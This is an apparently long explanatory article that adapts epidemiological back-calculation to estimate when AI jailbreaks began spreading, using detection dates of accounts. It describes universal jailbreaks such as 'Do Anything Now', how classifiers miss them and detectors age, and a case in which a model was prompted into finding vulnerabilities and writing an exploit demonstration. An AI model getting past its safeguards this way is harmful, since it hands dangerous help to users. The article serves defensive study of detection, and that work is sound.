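# Back-calculation from epidemiology applied to dating the spread of AI jailbreaks

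## What is being dated, and why detection comes late

Back-calculation is a statistical method that epidemiologists developed in the 1980s to trace the spread of HIV. A person can carry the virus for years before a doctor diagnoses it, so the diagnoses of any one year mostly record infections from earlier years. If researchers know how long that delay tends to last and how much it varies, they can work backwards from the dated diagnoses to the past infections that would account for them. Routine surveillance cannot replace this step, because for HIV it generally shows how many people have the infection and not how many newly acquired it, as *Unifying incidence and prevalence under a time-varying general branching process* (2021) points out. (That paper uses the word "back-calculation" for a neighbouring problem, getting from new infections to the number of people infected at a given time.)

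The same reasoning might show when a jailbreak began to circulate. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. The developer (the company that runs the model) may learn of one only after people have been using it for a while. By then, the developer may have a list of dates on which it caught particular accounts, much like a list of diagnosis dates. No published study appears to have applied back-calculation to jailbreak data yet.

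### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse requests they consider dangerous. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the conversation and block harmful requests or answers. Jailbreaks differ in how much of this protection they undo. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days was universal. A nonuniversal, or narrow, jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts.

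The difference matters for dating because a technique's spread can be dated only if the technique passes between accounts. A jailbreak built around a single harmful request is of little use to anyone but its creator, so Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, expect such jailbreaks to see less use than general ones. If only three accounts ever use a narrow jailbreak, the developer gets at most three dates, which are too few to form a curve.

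The work before a universal jailbreak's first real use can take an afternoon or more than a working week. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against an early set of the company's classifiers. Of 339 participants who got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions, only four got answers to all eight, and those four needed 50 hours on average. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The safeguards and the attackers differed between the two cases, so the figures do not show a trend.

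### How a jailbreak comes to light

The fastest safeguard is the classifier that runs during the conversation and blocks the jailbreak attempts it detects. Successful jailbreaks are, almost by definition, attempts it missed. Finding them therefore falls mostly to slower safeguards, which is the main reason detection comes late.

One of these is the later analysis of stored traffic. Anthropic runs a second set of classifiers offline, and noted in its 2025 report that they can outperform the real-time ones because they can take longer and use more computing power. A conversation that passed the real-time check may therefore be flagged days later. Stored traffic also helps against attacks that operate across many requests, which Anthropic gave as a reason for keeping it when the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Once one conversation looks suspicious, a reviewer can check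 the rest of the account's activity to decide whether it shows a jailbreak, a researcher's test or a false alarm.

Developers learn of other jailbreaks from outside sources. In 2025 Anthropic was paying between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks that could extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it had contractors watching public forums and black markets for more. Such reports can come before any account has drawn attention, but they reveal the technique, not its users. A researcher's report shows that the jailbreak works, and a forum post shows that it was available by the date of the post. Neither shows when another account first tried it.

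Detectors also miss more jailbreaks as they age. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of a ten-month collection of prompts from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels kept misses low, but the researchers warn that this works only while jailbreaks change gradually. A detector trained on older techniques is most likely to miss a truly new one, which is also the kind whose start a developer would most like to date.

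Software security has some measurements of how long such a gap can last. Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months, according to the summary in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. The 312-day average should not be applied to jailbreaks, because these flaws are in programs that run on other people's machines, whereas an AI developer can read much of the traffic to its own model. But the pattern of a long quiet period with few users, followed by many more after disclosure, does apply.

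### Four dates that are easy to confuse

The question "When did this jailbreak start?" has at least four answers. In an invented case, someone devises a jailbreak at home on 3 March, using a freely downloadable model. On 20 March that person first uses it on a commercial service, then passes it to friends, who pass it on. On 14 April the developer's offline classifier flags one of the accounts using the jailbreak, and a reviewer confirms that it got past the safeguards. On 2 May an analyst comparing eleven such accounts notices that they all used the same technique and names it.

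| Date | What happens | Days from emergence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Creation of the technique | −17 |
| 20 March | Emergence date on the service | 0 |
| 14 April | First detection of an account | 25 |
| 2 May | Recognition of a distinct technique | 43 |

Adoption is an account's first use of a given jailbreak, and corresponds to infection in the HIV case. Detection is the moment the developer identifies the account as using the jailbreak, and corresponds to diagnosis. The detection delay is the time between the two. The unit is the account rather than the person because a developer can count accounts, though one person may hold several.

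Methods that start from detections cannot date a jailbreak's creation, because nothing happens on the service when it is created. Creation may also come long before first use. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay built on a toy model of an attacker's choices, argues that a strategic attacker might hold a technique for months or years until a more capable model makes it worth using.

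The target is the emergence date, which is the date of the first adoption in the chain of use that the developer later detected. If a stranger had independently found the same jailbreak on 10 March, used it once and told nobody, that would count as an adoption, but it would not change the emergence date because it was outside that chain.

The first account detected may not be the first adopter. For example, the account flagged on 14 April might have adopted the jailbreak on 5 April, a detection delay of 9 days, while the first adopter, which began using it on 20 March, might not have been detected until 29 April, a delay of 40 days. The 25 days between emergence on 20 March and first detection on 14 April would then be neither account's detection delay.

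Until 2 May, the developer's files list the eleven accounts as unrelated breaches. Once the developer recognises that they used the same technique, it should keep each account's original detection date, which is the day it first caught that account using the technique, whatever it called the technique at the time. If the analyst enters 2 May for all of them, the file will show eleven detections in one day, and anyone working backwards from it may infer a burst of adoption that never happened.

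### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 was released to the public, so it had much heavier safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon nevertheless prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

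The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute. While the model was still offline, CNAS noted that the administration stressed the credibility of the partner who had reported the jailbreak, while Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

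Most of that argument was about what the technique could do, not whether anyone else had already been using it. The new classifier does not settle the second question, because blocking a request in July provides no information about requests in June. Yet Anthropic's own aim for Fable 5 depends on the answer. At launch the company said it wanted to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could "detect and prevent them before they are used at scale". Checking whether a developer has managed this for a particular jailbreak requires comparing the date of detection with the adoption curve, which is the number of new adoptions per day or week.

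Back-calculation could not have supplied that curve here, because the jailbreak came to light through a report and Anthropic's published accounts contain no series of detections to work back from. There was also little need for it. Public use of the technique on Fable 5 had to begin between the release on 9 June and the shutdown on 12 June, a window of about three days. (Statisticians call it censoring when a date is known only to lie within some interval or beyond some limit.) Because of a 30-day retention rule, the traffic from those days could still be searched. The method is better suited to a model that has been public for many months, when a good number of accounts have picked up the technique and the earliest logs are gone.

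### What the severity scales leave out

After the episode, Anthropic and CNAS each proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, and both proposals include an element that could be mistaken for a measure of spread. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, adds up scores for how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and its "discoverability". A technique gets the maximum discoverability score if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. CNAS's similar axis, "diffusion", runs from a single sophisticated team to an openly published prompt that anyone can find.

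Both scales rate how easily someone could obtain a technique, not how long people have been using it. A prompt posted on a public forum this morning scores at the top for discoverability even if nobody has tried it yet. A technique that a closed group has used every day for a year could score near the bottom, though it may have done far more harm. An emergence date would add the missing information about how long a technique has been in use.

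### The nearest published work

The closest research tests detectors and does not try to date anything. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dating from February to December 2023. They describe how users discover a jailbreak, share it on social platforms and then adopt it at scale, which is the process an adoption curve would trace. But privacy restrictions kept them from using the traffic of commercial services. For part of the data they simulated it, drawing each day's jailbreaks at random in proportion to the votes each had received on a website where people shared them. Vote totals are a fair sign of popularity, but they don't record an account's first use of a jailbreak or any date of detection.

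*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) measures detection delay using test streams in which the experimenters know exactly where the traffic changes. It counts the delay in observations after the change, not days. In one set of 10,640 streams, 507 raised an alarm after the change, all within 11 observations, but more than 95% of the streams raised no alarm after the change. The paper therefore reports the detection rate separately from the delay among detected streams. Similarly, a developer's list of caught accounts gives delays only for those accounts. The developer cannot determine from the list alone what share of adopting accounts it ever detects, which is the detection probability.

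## Recovering the infection curve from diagnosis dates

Developers detect jailbreaks some time after users adopt them, and the delay varies, so a list of detections gives a late and smoothed version of the adoption curve. Back-calculation tries to recover the original curve, but it needs the distribution of delays from another source. HIV researchers took theirs from separate studies that followed infected people, as Sun, Nishiura and Xiao explain in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* (2020). Once the delay distribution is available, the method is based on a single equation.

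### The equation

Take the people who became infected in one particular week, week $s$. One of them receives a diagnosis in week $t$ only if the delay lasts exactly $t-s$ weeks. If $\lambda_s$ people became infected in week $s$, and the probability of a delay of $t-s$ weeks is $f_{t-s}$, then about $\lambda_s f_{t-s}$ of them will receive their diagnosis in week $t$. Adding the contributions of all weeks up to $t$ gives

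$$\mu_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\lambda_s\,f_{t-s}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected number of diagnoses in week $t$. The number that doctors actually record, $y_t$, will differ from $\mu_t$ by chance. It also helps to have a symbol for the probability that a delay lasts at most $d$ weeks, which is $F_d=f_0+f_1+\dots+f_d$.

If time runs continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

$$\mu(t)=\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,f(t-s)\,ds$$

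Here $\lambda(s)$ is the rate of new infections at time $s$, $f$ is the probability density of the delay, $\mu(t)$ is the expected rate of diagnoses at time $t$, and time 0 is the start of the epidemic. This operation is a convolution, and estimating $\lambda$ from the diagnoses is a deconvolution. Both forms assume that the delay distribution is the same for every infection date. If it changes, $f$ must also depend on $s$.

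For a jailbreak, $\lambda_s$ is the number of adoptions in week $s$ and $\mu_t$ is the expected number of detections in week $t$. Suppose a developer catches 20% of adopting accounts in the week they adopt ($f_0=0.2$), 50% a week later ($f_1=0.5$) and 30% two weeks later ($f_2=0.3$). Suppose also that adoptions double each week, from 10 to 80. The expected detections are then as follows.

| Week of adoption | Adoptions | Detected in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Not yet detected |
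|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | | | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 80 | | | | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 150 | 2 | 9 | 21 | 42 | 76 |

The developer sees only the bottom row, up to the 42. Of those 42 accounts, 26 adopted the jailbreak in an earlier week. Every account in this example gets caught within two weeks of adopting, but adoption is growing so fast that more than half of all adopters are still undetected at the end of week four.

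If some accounts never come to light, the detection probability $P$ is below 1 and the calculation recovers $P\lambda_s$ instead of $\lambda_s$. Marschner (2020), in *Back-projection of COVID-19 diagnosis counts to assess infection incidence and control measures*, points out that if $P$ does not change over time, the curve is too low but its shape and peak date are unaffected. ("Back-projection" is another name for back-calculation.) The developer can therefore date the peak without knowing $P$.

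### Brookmeyer and Gail's minimum

The first versions of the method came from the statisticians Brookmeyer and Gail in 1986 and 1988, when the available data were counts of AIDS diagnoses. They took the number of infections up to the last date in the data as fixed but unknown, and called it $N$. By that date each of the $N$ people has either received a diagnosis in one of the weeks 1 to $T$ or is still waiting for one. (Their time units were longer than weeks, but the reasoning is the same.)

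Let $q_s$ be the share of the $N$ infections that fell in week $s$. The probability that a given infected person receives a diagnosis in week $t$ is then $p_t=\sum_{s\le t} q_s f_{t-s}$, which is the convolution again with shares in place of counts. Write $p$ for the sum of all the $p_t$ and $Y$ for the total number of diagnoses so far. The probability of the observed counts, which statisticians call the likelihood, is multinomial:

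$$L(N,q)=\frac{N!}{y_1!\cdots y_T!\,(N-Y)!}\;p_1^{y_1}\cdots p_T^{y_T}\,(1-p)^{N-Y}$$

The analyst chooses the $N$ and $q_s$ that maximize this expression. The last factor represents the $N-Y$ people who are infected but not yet diagnosed. Nobody has counted them, but the analyst can estimate their number from the delay distribution. In the jailbreak example, the probabilities of detection in weeks one to four are 0.013, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.28, which leaves a probability of 0.507 that an account has not yet been detected. For a given shape of curve, the best estimate of $N$ is very close to $Y/p$, which here is 74/0.493, or about 150.

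Brookmeyer and Gail described their result as a minimum size for the epidemic, partly because $N$ excludes people infected after the last date in the data. *An Application of the Backcalculation Method to Estimate Past HIV Infection Rates* (Ong, Quah and Low, 1998) shows how the same reasoning gives a lower bound on future diagnoses, using the delay distribution to project when people already infected will be diagnosed. In the example, the developer should expect to detect another 52 accounts in week five and 24 in week six even if nobody else adopts the jailbreak.

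Back-calculation also misses infections that never lead to a recorded diagnosis. *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, a report from a workshop at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, assumed that reported AIDS cases made up 75% of all severe illness from HIV, so it multiplied the back-calculated number of infections by 1.33. After adjustments of this kind, and after subtracting deaths, the statistical models' estimates of how many people were living with HIV in the United States in 1989 still ranged from 650,000 to 1.4 million.

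### An algorithm that assumes no particular shape

To use the multinomial likelihood, Brookmeyer and Gail had to choose a family of curves with only a few adjustable numbers. In 1991 Becker, Watson and Carlin published a method that lets each period have its own value. They assumed that infections arrive as a Poisson process, the standard model for independent events that happen at a varying rate. The diagnosis counts are then independent Poisson variables with means $\mu_t$, and their likelihood is

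$$L(\lambda)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mu_t^{\,y_t}\,e^{-\mu_t}}{y_t!}$$

Maximising this directly is awkward, because each $\mu_t$ mixes several unknown $\lambda_s$. It would be easy if the developer knew each detected account's week of adoption, since it could then simply count. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, is a general technique for this situation. It fills in the missing information with its expected value under the current guess, improves the guess, and repeats. Finney, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Back-projection improves inference from sparsely sampled genomic surveillance data*, derive the update in full. In the terms of the jailbreak example, the procedure runs like this:

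1. Start from any positive adoption curve, such as the same number every week.
2. Use the convolution to compute the detections $\mu_t$ that this curve implies.
3. Divide each week's actual detections among the possible weeks of adoption. Week $s$ receives $n_{s,t}=y_t\,\lambda_s f_{t-s}/\mu_t$ of the detections made in week $t$.
4. Add up what each week of adoption has received, and divide by the probability that an account from that week would have come to light by now: $\lambda_s^{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{F_{T-s}}\sum_{t\ge s} n_{s,t}$.
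5. Replace each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, for instance with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. In the first and last weeks, where one neighbour is missing, rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the curve hardly changes.

The four counts 2, 9, 21 and 42 add up to 74, so a flat starting estimate is 18.5 adoptions a week. On the first pass, step 3 assigns 12.6 of the 42 detections in week four to adoptions in week two, 21 to week three and 8.4 to week four itself. Only 20% of week four's adopters would have been detected by the end of that week, so step 4 divides the 8.4 by 0.2 and gets 42. The same calculation gives 14.7, 25.7 and 36.0 for weeks one to three. The flat line has become a rising curve, with values of 18.4, 25.5, 34.9 and 40.0 after smoothing.

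Steps 2 to 4 are the EM part. Step 5 is an addition, and the method does not work well without it.

Finney and colleagues ran the procedure separately for each variant of the COVID-19 virus. A developer facing several jailbreaks would likewise need a separate set of counts for each technique. Finney and colleagues first tested the procedure on 10,000 simulated epidemics with known infection dates. Their estimates of how much faster one variant spread than another were similar to those from the true dates. They then applied it to 30 regions with sparse sampling. An earlier analysis had excluded any period with fewer than 20 virus samples in five days. Applying the same cut-off to the back-projected numbers lengthened the usable record by about 19 days on average, and in South Africa it added roughly three weeks of the rise of Omicron in late 2021. Some of this gain arises because back-projection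 spreads each sample over several possible infection dates, which helps periods with few samples pass the cut-off without adding any new samples.

### One extra detection

There are as many unknowns as counts, so there seems to be a much simpler way to recover the curve. In the example, all detections in week one come from that week's adoptions, so there must have been $2/0.2=10$ adoptions. These account for 5 of the 9 detections in week two. The other 4 must come from people who adopted in week two, so there were $4/0.2=20$ of them. The same method gives 40 for week three and 80 for week four, and the inversion is exact.

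If the first count is 3 instead of 2 and the others are unchanged, week one's adoptions become $3/0.2=15$. These account for 7.5 of the 9 detections in week two, leaving 1.5, so week two has 7.5 adoptions. Week three then has 63.75 and week four has 39.4. One additional account detected in the first week changes the estimates from a steady doubling to a fall, a rise and another fall, and roughly halves the number of adoptions in the latest week.

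The error grows each week. The estimates for the four weeks are off by 5, −12.5, 23.75 and −40.6. If the series continued, the errors would keep alternating in sign, and each would eventually be about one and a half times as large as the one before. That one extra detection in week one would shift the estimate for week eleven by 855 accounts.

Chance alone often produces discrepancies of this size. A Poisson count with a mean of 2 equals 2 only 27% of the time. About one time in seven it is 4 or more, and a first count of 4 would give the impossible answer of −5 adoptions in week two. If all four counts vary this way, the exact answer has a standard deviation of 7 accounts in week one and 113 in week four, where the true figure is 80.

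Recovering the adoption curve from detection dates is an ill-posed problem, meaning that a tiny change in the data can produce a large change in the answer. Detection spreads each week's adopters over three weeks, so a curve that jumps up and down leaves nearly the same trace as a smooth one. For example, the detections implied by weekly adoptions of 10, 20, 40 and 80 differ by a single account from those implied by 15, 7.5, 63.75 and 39.4. Engineers have the same difficulty when they sharpen a blurred photograph and amplify its graininess, and Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, borrow some of their tools from that field.

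A better search for the maximum likelihood does not help. The zigzag reproduces the four counts exactly and contains no negative numbers, so it also maximizes the Poisson likelihood. If the EM steps run long enough without smoothing, they converge to this curve.

### The price of a stable answer

Every practical version of back-calculation therefore adds an assumption that does not come from the counts, usually that adoption changes gradually. Running the algorithm above with its smoothing step until it converges shows the effect of this assumption.

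| Week | True adoptions | Exact inversion, first count 3 | Smoothed, first count 2 | Smoothed, first count 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 63.75 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 39.4 | 52.4 | 52.3 |

The extra detection now changes each week's estimate by at most one account. But the smoothed curve is wrong even when the data are perfect. Adoption grew eightfold over the four weeks, while the smoothed estimate shows less than fourfold growth, because averaging each week with its neighbours raises the low start and lowers the high finish. A developer reading this curve would conclude that the jailbreak began with more users and spread more slowly than it did. The distortion would be smaller in a much longer series, but smoothing always makes a sharp rise look more gradual.

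Splines also impose gradual change. A spline consists of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots, so a handful of coefficients can describe decades of infections. With few knots the curve is stable but can miss sudden changes, and Sun and colleagues warn that with too many it starts to follow the noise. A step function is cruder and holds infections constant over each of several intervals, which can hide detail. For the United States, *Estimated Annual Number of HIV Infections* (Bosh, Hall and colleagues, 2021) reports back-calculated figures of 20,000 infections in 1981 and a peak of 130,400 in both 1984 and 1985, followed by a drop to about 84,000 a year. The two peak years are identical because the method produced only averages over two to four years, so it cannot show whether infections were still rising in 1985 or had already begun to fall. A monthly average would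 similarly hide the rise and fall of a jailbreak that passes through a forum and fades within ten days.

Bayesian statisticians express the assumption as a prior, a probability distribution over possible curves that they choose before looking at the counts. Carlin and Gelman (1993), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Backprojection*, tried one in which the square root of the infection rate takes a random step from each period to the next. Smaller steps produce a smoother curve, so the typical step size has the same role as the width of a smoothing window. A prior lets the analyst carry uncertainty about the curve, and in principle about the delay, through to the final answer. For jailbreaks, however, there is no stock of earlier adoption curves from which to estimate how large the steps should be.

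Some smoothing methods allow more abrupt changes. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) uses trend filtering to estimate rates such as the share of hospitalised patients who die. Trend filtering also fits polynomial pieces, but it lets the data determine where the curve bends. That flexibility could matter for jailbreaks, because a public post might multiply adoption overnight. With small counts, though, no method can reliably distinguish a real jump from random variation.

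When counts are large and the delay is short compared with the period of interest, a smoothed reconstruction can correct wrong conclusions drawn from the raw counts. Marschner used daily counts of COVID-19 diagnoses in Australia, totalling 6,943 up to 8 May 2020, and assumed an average delay of 7.2 days from infection to diagnosis. Marschner smoothed the counts with a one-week moving average, then applied the same smoothing on every pass of the algorithm. In the reconstruction, new infections peaked around 20 March, the day Australia closed its borders. Diagnoses kept rising after that, so anyone relying on the daily figures would have thought that the first restrictions had failed and only the later ones had worked. At the height of the outbreak, between half and three-quarters of the people infected so far had not yet been diagnosed.

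A developer would want to know something similar about a jailbreak, namely whether adoption began to fall before or after a change to the safeguards. Marschner, however, had thousands of cases and a delay distribution based on published studies. Also, although the decline coincided with the closing of the borders, this does not show that the closing caused it.

### The most recent weeks

Smoothing matters most at the end of the series, where the data are least informative. In the example, the developer has detected only 16 of the 80 accounts that adopted the jailbreak in week four. The other 64 are missing because of right truncation, meaning their delays are too long for the developer to have detected them yet. If only 40 accounts had adopted the jailbreak that week, the expected total of detections would have been 34 instead of 42. But a count with a mean of 42 is 34 or lower about one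 time in eight, so even a halving of adoption would be hard to distinguish from chance.

For AIDS the difficulty was far greater, because hardly anyone develops the disease within a year or two of infection. Carlin and Gelman noted that infections could have jumped in the latest year or two with almost no effect on the number of AIDS cases. An estimate for those years therefore extends the earlier curve, and its shape depends on the kind of smoothing. Suppose the example's figures of 20 and 40 adoptions for weeks two and three are reliable, but the data give no information about week four. A method that penalises any change estimates 40 for week four. One that penalises changes in slope continues the straight line to 60, and one that does the same on a logarithmic scale continues the doubling to 80.

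One of the estimates that CDC collected for its workshop came from an analyst named Hay, who fitted AIDS diagnoses up to 1989 with essentially one restriction, that infections in any year could not be negative. This gave about 10,000 new infections among American adults and adolescents from 1986 to 1988. CDC rejected this figure because tests of military personnel pointed to many more, and for its projections it used an alternative in which Hay had assumed 50,000. The later reconstruction reported by Bosh and colleagues, which uses data up to 2007, implies about 250,000 for the same three years. That is about 25 times Hay's original estimate, and only a small part of the gap arises because Hay started from somewhat lower case counts than CDC's.

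In a more recent reconstruction, the uncertainty grows towards the present. McDonald, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Progress towards HIV transmission elimination targets*, worked back from 8,045 people first diagnosed with HIV in Scotland between 1981 and 2022. They modelled infections as a spline with four knots, and their data from 1988 onwards included immune-cell counts, which help show how long a person has had the virus. They estimated 8,235 infections in total, peaking at about 260 a year in 1984 and 1985 and again at about 280 a year in 2006 and 2007. Their estimate was 258 for 2010 (95% confidence interval 240 to 273) and 52 for 2021 (42 to 114). The width of the interval therefore rose from about an eighth of the estimate in 2010 to more than the whole estimate in 2021.

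Even so, McDonald and colleagues gave a 100% probability that infections had fallen by at least 75% since 2010. An upper limit of 114 would mean a fall of only 56%, so the interval and the probability seem inconsistent.

A confidence interval that stays narrow for the most recent dates is a worse sign than one that widens. Carlin and Gelman, commenting on *Backcalculation of HIV Infection Rates* (Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, 1993), were puzzled that its estimates for the latest years had so little uncertainty. They suspected that those estimates depended mainly on smoothing because there was so little data. Ong and colleagues later applied a simplified version of Bacchetti's program to Malaysia. From 384 AIDS cases they estimated 41,648 HIV infections up to August 1996, with a confidence interval of about 3% either way. The interval was almost exactly as wide in August 1996 as in January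 1995, though far fewer of the later infections could have led to AIDS. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds would be complete only if the delay, the reporting and the degree of smoothing were all known for certain. A developer who saw such an interval around last week's adoptions should assume that it mostly reflects the smoothing.

One response is to leave out the end of the curve. Höhle's *backprojNP*, an R implementation of Becker's algorithm, lets the user ignore the final periods when the estimates there become unstable. This is reasonable for dating a jailbreak that emerged months ago, but it discards the weeks that show whether the jailbreak is still spreading.

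*Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) keeps the recent days but constrains their estimates more strongly. The method first recovers infections with a smoothed Poisson fit, then estimates the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Near the end of the series, it penalises changes in that number with a weight proportional to $1/F_d$, where $d$ is the time cases have had to appear by the end of the series. With the example's delays, the weight would be 1 for weeks with complete data, 1.4 for the week before last and 5 for the latest. The estimated reproduction number therefore flattens as the data become less complete. This penalty is separate from the general smoothness of the curve, whereas in the usual Bayesian methods one prior governs both. An analyst can therefore change only the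 assumption about recent days and see which conclusions depend on it.

Jahja and colleagues instead supplemented recent case reports with other data. They wanted to estimate when Americans with COVID-19 had developed symptoms, but case reports typically arrived about eight days after symptoms began. For the latest ten days, they combined the deconvolution with signals that change sooner, including doctors' visits, a Facebook survey and Google searches about loss of smell. The combined estimates were steadier than those from deconvolution alone and closer to the estimates the team made months later, once the missing reports had come in. A developer could perhaps use mentions of a technique on public forums in the same way, but it would first need data on past jailbreaks that included both the mentions and a reliable adoption curve.

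More detections will eventually fill in the recent weeks, but they cannot make up for not knowing the delay distribution. *Back-calculating the incidence of infection of leprosy in a Bayesian framework* treats it as impossible to estimate both the infections and the delays from the diagnosis counts alone. In the four-week example, for instance, detections of 2, 9, 21 and 42 fit adoptions of 10, 20, 40 and 80 with the delays assumed above, but they fit adoptions of 2, 9, 21 and 42 equally well if the developer catches every account in the week it adopts the jailbreak.

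## Which delay takes the place of the incubation period

The first back-calculations for HIV used the incubation period, the time from infection to AIDS. The choice is less obvious for jailbreaks, because several stages separate the day someone hears of a technique from the day the developer names it, and the time between any two of them could serve as $f$ in the convolution. A suitable delay must start at adoption, so that working backwards gives adoption dates. The developer must also be able to observe both ends of the delay for at least some accounts, to estimate how long it tends to last.

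### Four candidates

People learn of a jailbreak before they use it, often on websites that the developer does not run. *Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which users of the sites had labelled 1,405 as jailbreaks. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations, and many of the jailbreak prompts that people entered were exact copies of ones circulating online. A post has a date, but nobody records when a particular reader saw it. Even if someone could measure the delay from learning to first use, it would not help, because it ends at first use. An analyst would have to start from a list of first uses, which the developer lacks, and would end up with dates of exposure instead of dates of infection.

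The delay from a flag to human confirmation is much easier to measure. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag accounts or conversations for possible threats of violence, and trained staff then read them in context and either act on them or dismiss them. The company's own records contain the dates of both the flag and the review. But subtracting this delay from the confirmation date gives only the date of the flag, which may be weeks after adoption. In HIV surveillance, the equivalent delay is the time a report takes to get from the clinic to the health authority. A developer can avoid this delay by dating each detection by its flag and using the review only to decide whether the flag counts, though the newest flags will still be awaiting review.

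Anthropic may never have the second date for some business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*) describes a system in which automated monitoring sends flags directly to the customer. The customer's staff decide which flags are real, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them.

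A third possible delay is the time from anyone's first use of the technique to the developer's recognition of it as a distinct technique, which was 43 days in the invented case of March to May. Subtracting this delay from the recognition date would give the emergence date directly. But there is only one such delay per jailbreak, and the developer can measure it only after dating the first use by other means.

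Recognition also comes sooner when a technique spreads faster. Persist-3, the main detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, for example, averages its evidence over ten prompts and raises an alarm only if the average stays high for three steps in a row, so each decision uses the latest twelve prompts. If recognising a technique took twelve prompts, it would take twelve days at one use a day but a single day at twelve uses a day. The convolution requires a delay that does not depend on how many others have adopted the technique, so the delay until recognition is unsuitable even when its length is known.

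That leaves the detection delay, the time from an account's first use of the jailbreak to its detection. Working back over this delay from the detection dates gives adoption dates. The developer always knows when it detected an account, and the first use leaves a trace in the developer's traffic even if nobody recognises it at the time. After detecting an account, the developer can look for that trace in whatever logs it still has. It only needs to find the trace for enough accounts to estimate the distribution of delays.

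The delay is simpler to measure if it starts at an account's first attempt with a technique, not its first success. The developer then doesn't have to judge old answers, and an attempt is enough to show that the technique had reached that account. The two dates can differ because many attempts fail. Zhao and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if either of two moderation tools flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic. By that measure, "Do Anything Now" succeeded 16% of the time, and six other popular prompts succeeded between 38% and 71% of the time. If each attempt with "Do Anything Now" was independent, an account would have needed about six attempts on average to get its first success.

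### A testing delay, not a biological one

HIV has two delays that are easy to confuse. The first is biological, the untreated stage without symptoms. Sun and colleagues put its median length at 8 to 11 years, and more testing doesn't change it. The second runs from infection to a positive test and depends on how readily people get tested. In England and Wales, the average time to diagnosis fell between 2001 and 2010 because testing expanded.

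The detection delay for a jailbreak is like the second of these. An account's first use of the jailbreak may trigger a flag, so nothing has to develop inside the account before the developer can catch it. The delay depends on how often the account uses the jailbreak and how good the detector is.

*Back-calculating the incidence of infection of leprosy in a Bayesian framework* shows that the two kinds of delay can behave differently in one disease. The study fitted them separately to 49 patients, most of them soldiers who had spent a known, limited time in places where leprosy was common. It used gamma distributions, whose "shape" parameter describes how the chance of an event changes over time. A shape of 1 means the chance is the same in every period, while a larger shape means it starts near zero and rises. The estimated shape was 2.03 for the time from infection to symptoms and 1.03 for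 the time from symptoms to diagnosis. The second estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.73 to 1.37), but it is consistent with a roughly constant yearly chance of diagnosis once symptoms had appeared.

### The delay as a product of use and vigilance

The same idea gives a simple model for jailbreaks. Suppose an account uses the jailbreak $u$ times a day, and each use has a probability $q$ of producing a flag that leads to detection. The detection hazard, the chance per day that the developer detects a still undetected account, is then

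$$h = uq$$

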